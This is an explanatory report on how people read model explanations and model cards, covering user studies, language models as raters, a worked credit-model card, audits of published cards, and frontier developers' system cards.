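Readers like having text beside a plot. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared SHAP plots alone, plots with generic text, and plots with generated text tailored to the context. Laypeople rated their understanding higher with generic text than with plots alone, and highest with tailored text. Some particularly valued having the text in their own language. Experts preferred something shorter. In *XALIGN* (2026), which evaluates a visual tool for exploring explanations, experts suggested adding a written summary for people unfamiliar with such methods. Participants found it easy to see which features were important, but harder to work out why the model made a particular prediction.

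The paper on generated text treats its ratings as a sign of better comprehension. They may be, but the lending study shows that people's ratings of their own understanding can be a poor measure of it. Fluent text could make a reader more comfortable with a chart without correcting any misreadings, and a confident sentence that overstates what the chart shows would mislead the reader.

Letting people explore a model has had mixed results. Chromik and colleagues cite an experiment published in 2019 in which interactive explanations improved both people's understanding of a model and their sense of understanding it. Participants in their own study could also change a borrower's details and see how the prediction changed, but they averaged fewer than three correct answers out of eight. They had only ten minutes to explore a model with seven inputs that interact.

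In the DashAI study, half the participants worked through the three explanatory charts one at a time and the other half saw them together. Satisfaction was similar in both groups (p = 0.38), but with ten people in each, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

Testing readers on the model's behaviour looks more promising. After the lending study, 85% of the supervised participants and 69% of the online ones agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. One participant wanted to repeat the exercise and expected to do much better. No one repeated it, so it remains unknown whether the test teaches people about the model or only makes them humbler about their understanding.

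Lower confidence can be useful. Okeson and colleagues found that extra rankings made developers less sure of themselves and prompted some of them to look for faults. An organisation should have a better reason to drop such an exercise than that people dislike how it makes them feel. Schuff and colleagues cite a classroom experiment in which students who had to work actively learned more than those who attended a lecture, but felt they had learned less.

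An approval committee could run a version of this test in 15 minutes. A staff member picks eight held-out cases, hides the model's predictions, and asks each reviewer to place every case in one of five risk ranges. Someone guessing at random would get 1.6 right on average and would have about a 6% chance of getting four or more. A reviewer who gets only two right after studying the charts does not yet know how the model behaves, even if they feel they do.

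### Who took part, and what they had to decide

Most participants in these experiments are not overseers. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) concerns conversational guidance for people who read too much into local feature importance and ICE curves for credit applications. Of its 316 participants, only six said they had extensive knowledge of credit applications, and 91 had little or none. Eleven had extensive knowledge of AI.

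A bank validator knows far more about credit than the participants in these experiments and has days instead of minutes, so validators probably make some of these mistakes less often. But they also have deadlines, colleagues who want the model approved, and other models to review. The findings about data scientists suggest that expertise alone does not make people look critically at a chart. The experiments are therefore better evidence that these misreadings happen easily than evidence of how often officials make them.

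The larger limitation is that readers in these studies agreed with statements, predicted outputs or rated charts, which are quite different tasks from deciding whether a hospital should use a model. A reviewer can read every chart correctly and still approve a model that will hurt people, or misread a chart but reject the model for a good reason unrelated to it.

Suppose reviewers examine 20 models, ten of which contain a planted fault such as the asthma pattern. Without charts, they reject four of the faulty models and one of the sound ones. With charts, they reject seven of the faulty models and four of the sound ones. It would be accurate to report that charts raised the detection of faults from 40% to 70%, but the reviewers make seven wrong decisions either way. The charts have made them more suspicious of all the models without making them better at telling faulty ones from sound ones.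 Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm comes from approving a faulty model compared with rejecting a sound one.

Experiments on how people use a model's individual outputs have had mixed results. Schuff and colleagues review several of them. In one, on predicting share prices, explanations made people better at judging whether the model was right. In another, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong outputs. Participants have also preferred and trusted an interface that led them to worse decisions than the alternative did. Explanations can evidently help, but users' liking for them is not evidence that they do.

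### Language models as readers and judges

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use a language model instead of human readers. In *ConSim* (2025), the language model first receives a description of the task and sometimes a global explanation of the classifier. It then sees examples with the classifier's predictions and has to predict the classifier's output on new ones. If it does better with the explanation than without it, the explanation is taken to be informative.

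*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) states the weakness in its title: "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations". If the classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative and is right 95% of the time, a language model that ignores the explanation and just reads the reviews will match the classifier on nearly all of them. The language model's score then measures how well it reads reviews. The later paper did reproduce the original's broad ordering of explanation methods, with the same three above the baseline of no explanation and the same two near the bottom. This is reassuring about the software, but it doesn't establish that the methods would rank the same way by how much they help human readers.

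Other researchers use a language model to rate explanations. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user and rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities. The explanations included partial dependence plots and permutation importance. The ratings averaged 5.70 for clarity but 3.03 for transparency and 2.89 for actionability, meaning how far an explanation helps someone take the right next step. The model generally gave the lowest ratings when playing an end user.

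Permutation importance received the highest ratings for simplicity, overall interpretability and helping users place the right amount of trust in a model. The simplicity rating agrees with the experiment on 200 people, who also found feature importance easy to understand. The trust rating is harder to accept, because those people confidently misread feature importance.

The ratings for faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning, deserve particular suspicion. The choice of explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in them. The prompt told the language model which method had produced each explanation, and the language model could not run the predictive model to check, so it may simply have been repeating what it had learned about each method's reputation. For SHAP and LIME, the researchers also ran a technical check that removes features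 in order of their claimed importance and records how much the output changes. The faithfulness ratings barely correlated with the results of this check (−0.13), although they agreed closely with measures of how stable the explanations were.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the language model's ratings of four written explanations with those of 48 people and found a correlation of 0.69. They calculated it from 32 pairs of average ratings, one for each explanation on each of eight qualities. Pooling the qualities can produce a high correlation even if people and the language model disagree about which explanation is best, as long as both rate explanations in general as clearer than they are actionable. On actionability alone, the correlation was −0.89, so the language model tended to give lower ratings to the explanations that people found more useful for making a decision. Four explanations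 are too few to conclude much from that figure, or from the perfect correlation for simplicity, since two random rankings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical.

All four explanations concerned a single telephone customer and used SHAP or a method that lists changes that would alter a prediction, so the comparison does not directly support the language model's ratings of partial dependence plots or permutation importance. The researchers recommend using such ratings to screen large numbers of explanations before people test the most promising ones, which is sensible as long as those tests take place.

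## What goes into a model card and how to read one

A model card should describe the training data and state the threshold, which experts looked for in a SHAP plot but did not find. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a card of one or two pages. The team presented the idea at a conference in January 2019, when Margaret Mitchell was at Google. She later reviewed Rotterdam's accuracy curve.

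Model cards were a response to failures that came to light only after systems were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and then helped to show that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Commercial models had little or no documentation of how well they worked or for whom.

Electronics manufacturers publish datasheets showing how each component performs under different test conditions. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, borrows the idea for datasets. Each datasheet explains why and how the dataset's makers collected it, what it contains and what biases it may have. IBM's FactSheets, from the same year, cover a whole AI service and are modeled on the declarations of conformity that suppliers issue in other industries.

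### The nine parts, for one credit model

The proposed card has nine parts. The table lists them in order, with a weak and a useful entry for the lender's credit model.

| Part | Weak entry | Useful entry | Decision the useful entry supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | "An advanced credit scoring model." | "Credit model 3.2, gradient boosting, four inputs, built by our risk team in March 2026. Replaces version 3.1." | Whether the test results on file describe the version about to go live |
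| Intended use | "For assessing credit risk." | "Helps loan officers decide on personal loans up to £20,000. Not for business loans, or for applicants whose oldest account is under six months old." | Whether to let the small-business team use it |
| Factors | "Performance may vary." | "Errors may vary with age, sex and country of birth. We tested by age and sex. We have no data on country of birth." | Whether to order another test before approval |
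| Metrics | "87% accurate." | "We report wrong refusals and missed defaults separately, at a threshold of 0.20. We chose 0.20 because a missed default costs us five times as much." | Whether a lender with different costs should move the threshold |
| Evaluation data | "Tested on a large, representative dataset." | "2,000 personal loans from 2025, picked at random and kept out of training. All went to people we had approved, so we have no results for people we turned down." | Whether to trust the figures for a riskier group of applicants |
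| Training data | "Proprietary." | "8,000 personal loans from 2025. We cannot release the records. 12% of borrowers were under 25, and none lived in Scotland." | Whether a Scottish lender needs a trial on its own records |
| Quantitative analyses | "Works well for all ages." | "Of the borrowers who repaid, the model would have refused 30% of those under 25 and 7.5% of the rest." | Whether a person should review refusals of young applicants |
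| Ethical considerations | "We take fairness seriously." | "A wrong refusal may push someone to a much more expensive lender. We do not know how often this happens." | Whether to set up an appeal route before launch |
| Caveats and recommendations | "Use with care." | "No loan in our data went through a recession. Test again if the default rate passes 12%." | When to suspend the model |

Most of the weak entries could be true, but nobody can act on them. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) used a test that separates the two columns fairly well. They searched more than 1,200 sentences from ten model cards and ten datasheets for statements that a software engineer could turn into a requirement. They counted sentences that gave a purpose, a capability, a measurable level of performance or a limit on use, and excluded those that only described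 the model's architecture or expressed an aspiration. They found a good deal of usable material, but also repetition and uneven detail, even though they had deliberately looked for high-quality documents.

An overseer can test a model card's intended-use entry by trying to rewrite it as a requirement. A useful entry can become "If the applicant's oldest account is under six months old, the system shall send the application to a loan officer", which a programmer can implement and an auditor can check. The entry "For assessing credit risk" is too vague to rewrite this way.

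The metrics entry deserves the most suspicion, because a developer can pick the most flattering figure. The lender's "87% accurate" is true, but approving everybody would score higher. For models that sort cases into two classes, Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing four error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritised:

| Error rate | In the lender's case | Result |
|---|---|---|
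| False positive rate | Refused, out of those who repaid | 180 of 1,800, or 10% |
| False negative rate | Approved, out of those who defaulted | 80 of 200, or 40% |
| False discovery rate | Repaid, out of those refused | 180 of 300, or 60% |
| False omission rate | Defaulted, out of those approved | 80 of 1,700, or 4.7% |

The last figure would probably appear in a sales brochure. An applicants' group would quote the third, because it shows that most of the people the model refuses would have repaid.

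The factors section of the card should list both the characteristics that might affect performance and the ones the developer tested, and explain any difference. In their example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs, Mitchell and colleagues listed gender, age, race, skin type, camera and lighting as relevant, but reported results only for gender and age, because the public dataset they used had no labels for the others. A buyer can see that nobody tested the model by skin type. For a credit model, the equivalent of the camera might be the credit bureau that supplied the file.

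Developers often have good reasons to keep training records confidential. In that case, Mitchell and colleagues ask them for basic details of how groups are distributed in the data. The source of the data also matters, to policymakers as well as buyers. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) discuss a public collection of images and captions that turned out to contain child sexual abuse material. They argue that the model card did not include enough about the training data's source to meet policymakers' needs.

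### Results for each group, and uses to avoid

Most of a model card's nine parts resemble those of a product manual. The distinctive requirement is disaggregated evaluation, meaning separate test results for each group or condition. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of car safety, where engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

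The lender's overall rate of wrong refusals conceals a similar problem:

| Borrowers who repaid | Number | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 25 and over | 1,600 | 120 | 7.5% |
| All | 1,800 | 180 | 10% |

The overall rate of 10% is close to the rate for older borrowers because there are eight times as many of them. An average mostly reflects the largest group, so it is least informative about the people the developer had the least data on.

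Breaking results down by one characteristic at a time may not be enough. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost a lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The court reasoned that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Error rates can miss a problem in the same way. Suppose the 1,800 borrowers who repaid consist of 450 foreign-born women, 450 foreign-born men, 450 locally born women and 450 locally born men. If the model wrongly refuses 18% each of the foreign-born women and the locally born men, and 2% of each of the other two groups, the error rate is 10% for women, men, people born abroad and people born locally. The difference is visible only when the results are broken down by sex and birthplace together.

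Rates are also less certain for smaller groups, so each one needs an interval. If a model wrongly refuses 60 of 200 young borrowers, the rate is 30% and the 95% interval is about 24% to 37%. If it wrongly refuses 6 of 20, the rate is still 30%, but the interval is about 12% to 54%, which is too wide for a committee to tell whether the problem is modest or severe.

The proposal's second example card covers a model that scores how toxic online comments are, and shows how much these figures can change between versions. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had discovered. The developers retrained it, and by version 5 it performed much more evenly across such terms, so a moderator could not have relied on one version's card to judge the other.

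Error rates hold only for the kind of case the developer tested, so the list of out-of-scope uses matters as much as the figures. A model will still produce an output for other cases. The credit model will score a bakery, and the smile detector will return an answer to an employer who wants to know whether staff are happy. The smile detector's card warns against using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only whether a face looked like it was smiling.

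Mitchell and colleagues based the out-of-scope uses section on warning labels for food and toys. They suggest that it cover the mistakes users are likely to make and name a better model where one exists. A blanket warning against "any unintended use" protects the developer, but a buyer can't check a planned use against it.

### OpenAI's card for a child-safety classifier

On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Online platforms use such classifiers to find new material, which they cannot identify by matching it to digital fingerprints of known images. The card covers most of the nine parts under its own headings, including data, training, intended uses and known limitations, and has a separate section on demographic performance.

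The headline figures released with the classifier were averages. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so reviewers would have 480 fewer images to look at.

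The demographic section adds something the averages could not show. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlight these detection rates for the main signal:

| Racial tag on the abusive image | Detected | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 61.3% | 387 |
| Other reported groups | 84.5% to 90.3% | 97 to 155 |

The classifier therefore misses abusive images tagged as Black at 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups. If one abusive image in ten had that tag and the classifier detected 88% of the rest, the overall detection rate would be about 85%, and a reader who saw only that figure would not suspect such a large gap.

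Given these figures, a deployer can keep fingerprint matching and user reports running alongside the classifier, and make sure nobody treats an unflagged image as cleared. It can also consider a lower threshold, which would catch more abusive images in every group but require more reviewers, and ask OpenAI for the group rates at that threshold. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) also suggests sending images of kinds that a classifier handles badly to human reviewers. That is harder for this gap, because the platform would first need to identify images of Black children, probably with another model that makes its own mistakes.

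The usual advice that buyers repeat the test on their own cases is of little use here, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. Buyers therefore depend on the model card much more than a lender or a hospital would.

The card's figures show a gap but not its cause, so a buyer cannot tell whether more training images would close it. The figures apply to real uploads only if the test images resemble those uploads. Rodriguez and colleagues add that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which makes it hard to know how the result would apply in another country. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from an organisation that makes open-source safety tools, notes that the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

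ROOST also draws attention to the card's explanation of why precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, can be very different on real traffic than on a test set. As an invented example, suppose a classifier flags 80% of abusive images and 0.1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half abusive, more than 99% of its flags are correct. On a platform where one image in 10,000 is abusive, a million uploads produce 80 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so precision is about 7%, and a platform that planned its review team around the test-set figure would have far too few reviewers.

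Mitchell co-wrote the article by Rodriguez and colleagues, who think the card advances child safety and that OpenAI deserves credit for exposing the disparity but "should be expected to investigate its causes and demonstrate improvement". They are not wholly disinterested. Several of them had campaigned for such cards, and one of them, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into its own software. Still, their demand for a follow-up is specific enough for anyone to check against the next version of the card.

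In April, François and colleagues had answered two objections to publishing such cards. The first is that describing weaknesses helps offenders evade detection. They reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that safety should not rest on secrecy. The second is that the field has no common benchmark. They reply that developers can publish imperfect tests and describe the imperfections. This second reply is only partly satisfying because no competitor had published a card, so a buyer could reject OpenAI's classifier for a known flaw and choose a rival with a worse one that nobody has measured. François and colleagues propose that trusted bodies hold a secure set of test images, run every developer's model on it and return results by group, which would remove the advantage rivals gain from leaving their flaws unmeasured.

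OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers another of the company's models, a general one for detecting harmful content. It gives a score for each type of content, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. A forum could reasonably decide from these scores that people should check for threats. The document doesn't give results for different groups of people, though. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may be biased and describes a remedy that improved the detection of hateful content in an earlier version, but the forum still can't tell from this whether the current version wrongly flags posts about a minority.

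The guidance on out-of-scope use for the same family of models is much better. In its instructions, OpenAI warns developers never to send suspected child abuse images to the general model, and directs approved organisations to the specialised classifier.

### Where rankings and curves belong

Mitchell and colleagues mention interpretability results only as an optional extra. If a developer includes an importance ranking or a partial dependence plot, it fits best under quantitative analyses, after the error rates for each group. The order matters because age is not an input to the lender's model, so a ranking alone would not show the gap between age groups.

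Each chart needs the kind of caption described earlier, giving the method, the data and the limits of what the chart shows. The version number in the caption is especially important in a card because developers tend to update cards one part at a time, and a curve drawn for version 3.1 can easily remain in the card for version 3.2. The other parts of the card can also show which charts to include. For instance, if the factors entry names age as relevant, the developer should draw a separate curve for borrowers under 25.

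### Interactive cards and their readers

Mitchell and colleagues suggested that a digital card should have a slider for the decision threshold. Suppose the lender's card had one, with results by age:

| Threshold | Wrongly refused, under 25 | Wrongly refused, 25 and over | Defaults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 1,600 (7.5%) | 80 of 200 |
| 0.30 | 30 of 200 (15%) | 40 of 1,600 (2.5%) | 120 of 200 |

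Moving the slider to 0.30 halves the number of young borrowers wrongly refused but adds 40 missed defaults. The gap between the age groups shrinks from 22.5 to 12.5 percentage points, but young borrowers become six times as likely as older ones to be wrongly refused, up from four times. A committee that had agreed only to "reduce the disparity" would have to decide whether it meant the difference or the ratio. It would not have seen the need for that decision from a card with results for a single threshold.

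There is still little research on whether such features help. In 2022 Anamaria Crisan and colleagues interviewed 30 people while they used standard and interactive cards for language models, first experts and then analysts without specialist training. They concluded that interactivity, careful design, plain wording and visible warnings helped the analysts navigate the cards. Such interviews are useful for finding out what confuses people, but they cannot establish how often a reader would make a better decision with an interactive card than with a printed page.

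*What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. But people can download a model without reading its card, and a well-presented card might attract users without making them more careful.

Model cards may be least useful to the people with most at stake. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to seek a remedy, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better. Someone refused a loan would get little from "false discovery rate: 60%". "Of every ten people this model refuses, six would have repaid" gives the same information in words the applicant could quote in a complaint. Huang and colleagues likewise favour descriptions that give a policymaker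 enough to ask follow-up questions, even if they would not satisfy a researcher.

Even a well-designed model card depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that any standard format could prevent misleading entries, at least in the near term, and wanted outside audits as well. Cards can also be incomplete, so some designers have tried to put gentle pressure on developers to fill them in. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explores nudging data scientists to document a model properly while they build it. ROOST's moderation software, Coop, shows a platform's staff a model card for every outside tool the platform connects to it, with empty fields where the vendor has supplied no information.

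## What published model cards contain and leave out

Developers leave many parts of a model card empty, usually the same ones. *What's documented in AI?* covered 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found a card in 32,111 of them, or 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers then searched every card for keywords that mark a section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

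| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A keyword search can show that a section exists but can't assess its quality. When the researchers sorted the sentences by topic, they found performance results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, although some developers may have put results under another heading. The results were mostly averages over a whole test set rather than results for each group.

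About 85% of the environmental sections matched the templates of two tools that automatically write part of a model's card while building the model. Developers evidently document more when it takes no effort, but a tool can only record information it already has, such as training settings and energy use.

### Later audits of smaller samples

Later audits covered fewer cards in more detail. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked ten cards against 43 ethical requirements, drawn mainly from 26 guidelines on AI ethics. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten explained the quality of the data, training or results, and six assessed the risks of using the model. None, including the five praised cards, explained how the developer would keep checking accuracy after release. The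 cards also contained little about explainability, fairness and users' autonomy. Ten cards are too few to estimate how often model cards in general omit these topics.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, rated 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its performance measures and the computing power it needs. About 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability. An overseer will therefore usually not find an importance ranking or a partial dependence plot in a card.

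These figures don't show that cards have improved since 2022, because a passing mention was enough to count as coverage and the 100 cards came from a deliberately varied selection of models. The cards used 947 different section names, which made them hard to compare. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings, so a buyer who searches for "intended use" can easily miss it.

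The most detailed picture of what good cards lack is a by-product of another project. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, picked 48 long cards from the 1,000 most popular models, at most one per organisation. They had a language model sort each card's text into the template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, and corrected the result by hand. Some parts of the template stayed empty:

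| Part of the card | Empty, out of 48 cards |
|---|---|
| Training datasets | 3 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 |
| Factors the developer tested | 27 |
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 |
| Decision threshold | 45 |

The last row is partly excusable, because a model that writes text or draws pictures may have no threshold. The row above it is more worrying, because 44 of these 48 cards would not show a difference like the one in the earlier example, where the model wrongly refused mainly foreign-born women and locally born men.

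### Popular models and their cards

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, whose numerical weights anyone can download and modify. In January 2026, 99.6% of them had a card and 75.2% had some safety information. Only 21.2% of the cards referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model.

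The figure for safety information overstates how much the cards disclose, because it is based on keywords. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contain statements such as "may generate harmful content" without describing a test or a failure. The figure for use policies has a different problem. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample, but the cards and licences don't mention it, so someone who read only the card would conclude that Alibaba had no such policy.

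In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 Hugging Face models and found that popular models had longer cards. The median length was 451 words for the most downloaded tenth and about 230 to 240 words for unpopular models. They also read 18 cards of popular models, and a keyword check found mentions of intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of them. Because the sample is so small, the true share among popular models could be from about 41% to 87%.

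Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card said about safety and governance. They compared only models in the top 500 and counted safety keywords instead of words, which may explain why their result seems to disagree with Wu and colleagues' finding about popularity. A popular model may well have a long card because the card contains code examples and links to papers, which Wu and colleagues also found to be more common in popular models' cards. Neither study shows that a longer card makes a model popular.

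### Why the gaps persist

Model cards are largely voluntary and rarely checked, and Mamirov and colleagues point out that users have no practical way to tell whether a card is complete or accurate. They also blame competing formats and poor coordination between the engineers, safety teams and communications staff who each hold part of the information.

Writing the card is probably not the main obstacle. For *What's documented in AI?*, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged nearly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. Testing a model on every relevant group takes far longer, and an outsider writing the card afterwards cannot report tests that nobody ran.

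Disclosing a weakness can also harm the developer, because critics can quote it and buyers may turn to a rival that has measured nothing. OpenAI took this risk with its child-safety classifier. The audits did not measure how much the risk deters disclosure, but the wording of the cards is consistent with such an effect. Among the 100 most downloaded models in the 2022 sample, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production, which shifts responsibility to the user without revealing any particular fault. Only about three in ten discussed the limits of the training data.

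Modified models cause a third problem. Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of other developers' models, and Toma and colleagues note that the cards for these versions often extend the original card. Suppose a base model refused 98% of harmful requests in its developer's tests, and a second developer retrains it on customer service transcripts and copies the card. The 98% figure is still true of the base model, but retraining may have changed the refusal rate, which nobody has measured for the new model.

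A model can inherit behaviour from another company's model if its developer trains it on text that the other model wrote, or on that model's judgements of good and bad answers. Chae and colleagues found that cards rarely disclose this in any standard way, so users can't tell where a model's tendency to refuse requests came from. Some cards do name the earlier model that the new one was built on, and warn that the new model may share its biases. The warning is sensible, but it is a guess rather than the result of testing the new model.

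### Cards that a language model writes

Since developers are reluctant to write cards, several researchers have tried to automate the job. Toma and colleagues gave a language model the files in a model's repository, including any research paper, and asked it to fill in the template. They did this for the same 48 models, which allowed a comparison with the human-written cards.

Two other language models then checked every section against the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). The other 22 had one to three wrong sections each, about 31 in total, or roughly 2% of all sections. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were plausible but unsupported inferences, such as assuming from a model's name that it specialised in a certain language. The rest were citations that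 the checkers could not verify or that conflicted with another source. The researchers had caused about half of these by removing or shortening files.

Some mistakes came from the developers' own documents. The paper for one speech recognition model describes an input with 80 channels, but the model's configuration file specifies 128. The generated card repeated the paper's figure. A person writing the card in a hurry could have made the same mistake.

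The low error rate suggests that the generated cards can supply basic facts in a standard order, but it gives less assurance about the parts an overseer needs most. The checkers compared the cards with the files, not with the models' behaviour, so a developer's false claim would pass if the card repeated it. The generated cards also left the training datasets blank for 17 models, compared with 3 for the human-written cards, and left results for combinations of groups blank for 41.

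The generated cards scored 0.9 for similarity of meaning to the human-written ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. But some of the highest scores were for sections such as decision thresholds, which were often empty in both cards.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested card writing on 2,541 cases in which a language model had to write a card for a model or dataset from its research paper alone. Systems that filled in more fields tended to be less faithful to the evidence. For oversight, it is better for a system to leave a field empty than to invent an answer, because an invented answer gives reviewers no reason to ask the developer for the missing information.

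Rearranging an existing card is a safer use of the technology. When Toma and colleagues used it to sort the 48 cards into the template, a median of 4.5% of the facts went missing, and 10% of the sections needed corrections for invented or misread content. Most of these corrections were in sections that require interpretation, such as intended users and ethical considerations.

### Documents for models that take free text

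For the lender's credit model, a complete card could include a ranking of its four inputs and a curve for each. A chatbot has no such list of inputs, and treating each word position in a prompt as a feature would not solve the problem. Shuffling the third word among a thousand prompts would produce mostly gibberish. Setting the third word to "bank" in every prompt would not produce a useful curve, because the word means different things in different sentences and the outputs are texts that cannot be averaged.

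Some methods estimate how much each word in a prompt affected a particular answer. These explanations are local, so they may not apply to the next prompt, which will contain different words. No one can try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 words.

Developers therefore describe overall behaviour by running the model on large sets of test prompts and reporting how often it does something, such as refusing a dangerous request or inventing a fact. They usually publish the results in a system card, a longer document that covers the model and its safeguards. The same model can behave very differently with and without those safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that the company released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks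 in biology and cybersecurity.

A test result for free text is weaker evidence than it may look. If a model produces no harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million conversations. Even that limit assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what people will ask. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

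### How the developers' documents differ

System cards are far longer than the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 recent model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading. Anthropic's were the longest on average.

Model cards give some topics much more space than others. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the chapter on data and training begins on page 6 and ends by page 7, while the chapter on monitorability (how well people can oversee the model by reading its reasoning and watching its actions) takes up about 28 pages. OpenAI's earlier *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the training data for GPT-5.2 as information from the public internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers. This description is so general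 that a hospital couldn't tell from it whether the data contained much medical text in its patients' languages.

Anthropic and OpenAI put most of their findings in one document, whereas Google DeepMind publishes full results on severe risks in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. Someone who reads only the card therefore sees the conclusion without most of the evidence. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised more information about training data and intended uses than in earlier cards. The accompanying safety report describes estimates of the harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse as "highly uncertain".

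Meta's documents have also changed in emphasis. Mamirov and colleagues found that the documentation for Llama 4, an open-weight model, stressed its environmental footprint, its safeguards and how developers could adapt it. For the later Muse Spark, Meta published a Safety & Preparedness Report, one of the documents compared in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. That essay proposes a useful test for any such document, which is whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk.

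Developers vary widely in how much testing they report. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) credited Anthropic with more than ten highly detailed evaluations of biological and chemical risks for Claude 4 Opus. It rated Google's detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate and found no such evaluations for DeepSeek's R1. Campsie and colleagues warn that even when two developers report the same benchmark, they may have used different subsets of the tasks, or allowed their models different tools or different amounts of time to reason.

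The timing of publication has also varied. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a card. According to Fortune (2025), Google said on 2 April that a card was "forthcoming" but had still not published one a week later. A card published after release cannot help people decide whether to use the model when it first becomes available. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November 2026, the day it released the model.

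Developers now release models so often that many documents lean on earlier ones:

- Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card sends readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable use and for more about known limitations.
- OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judges the risk partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

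This avoids repetition, and the addendum and the Opus card contain new test results. But an overseer has to read two documents to assess one model, and should ask which figures the developer measured again.

### Scoring developers on transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in May 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, when xAI, the developer of Grok, scored 14.

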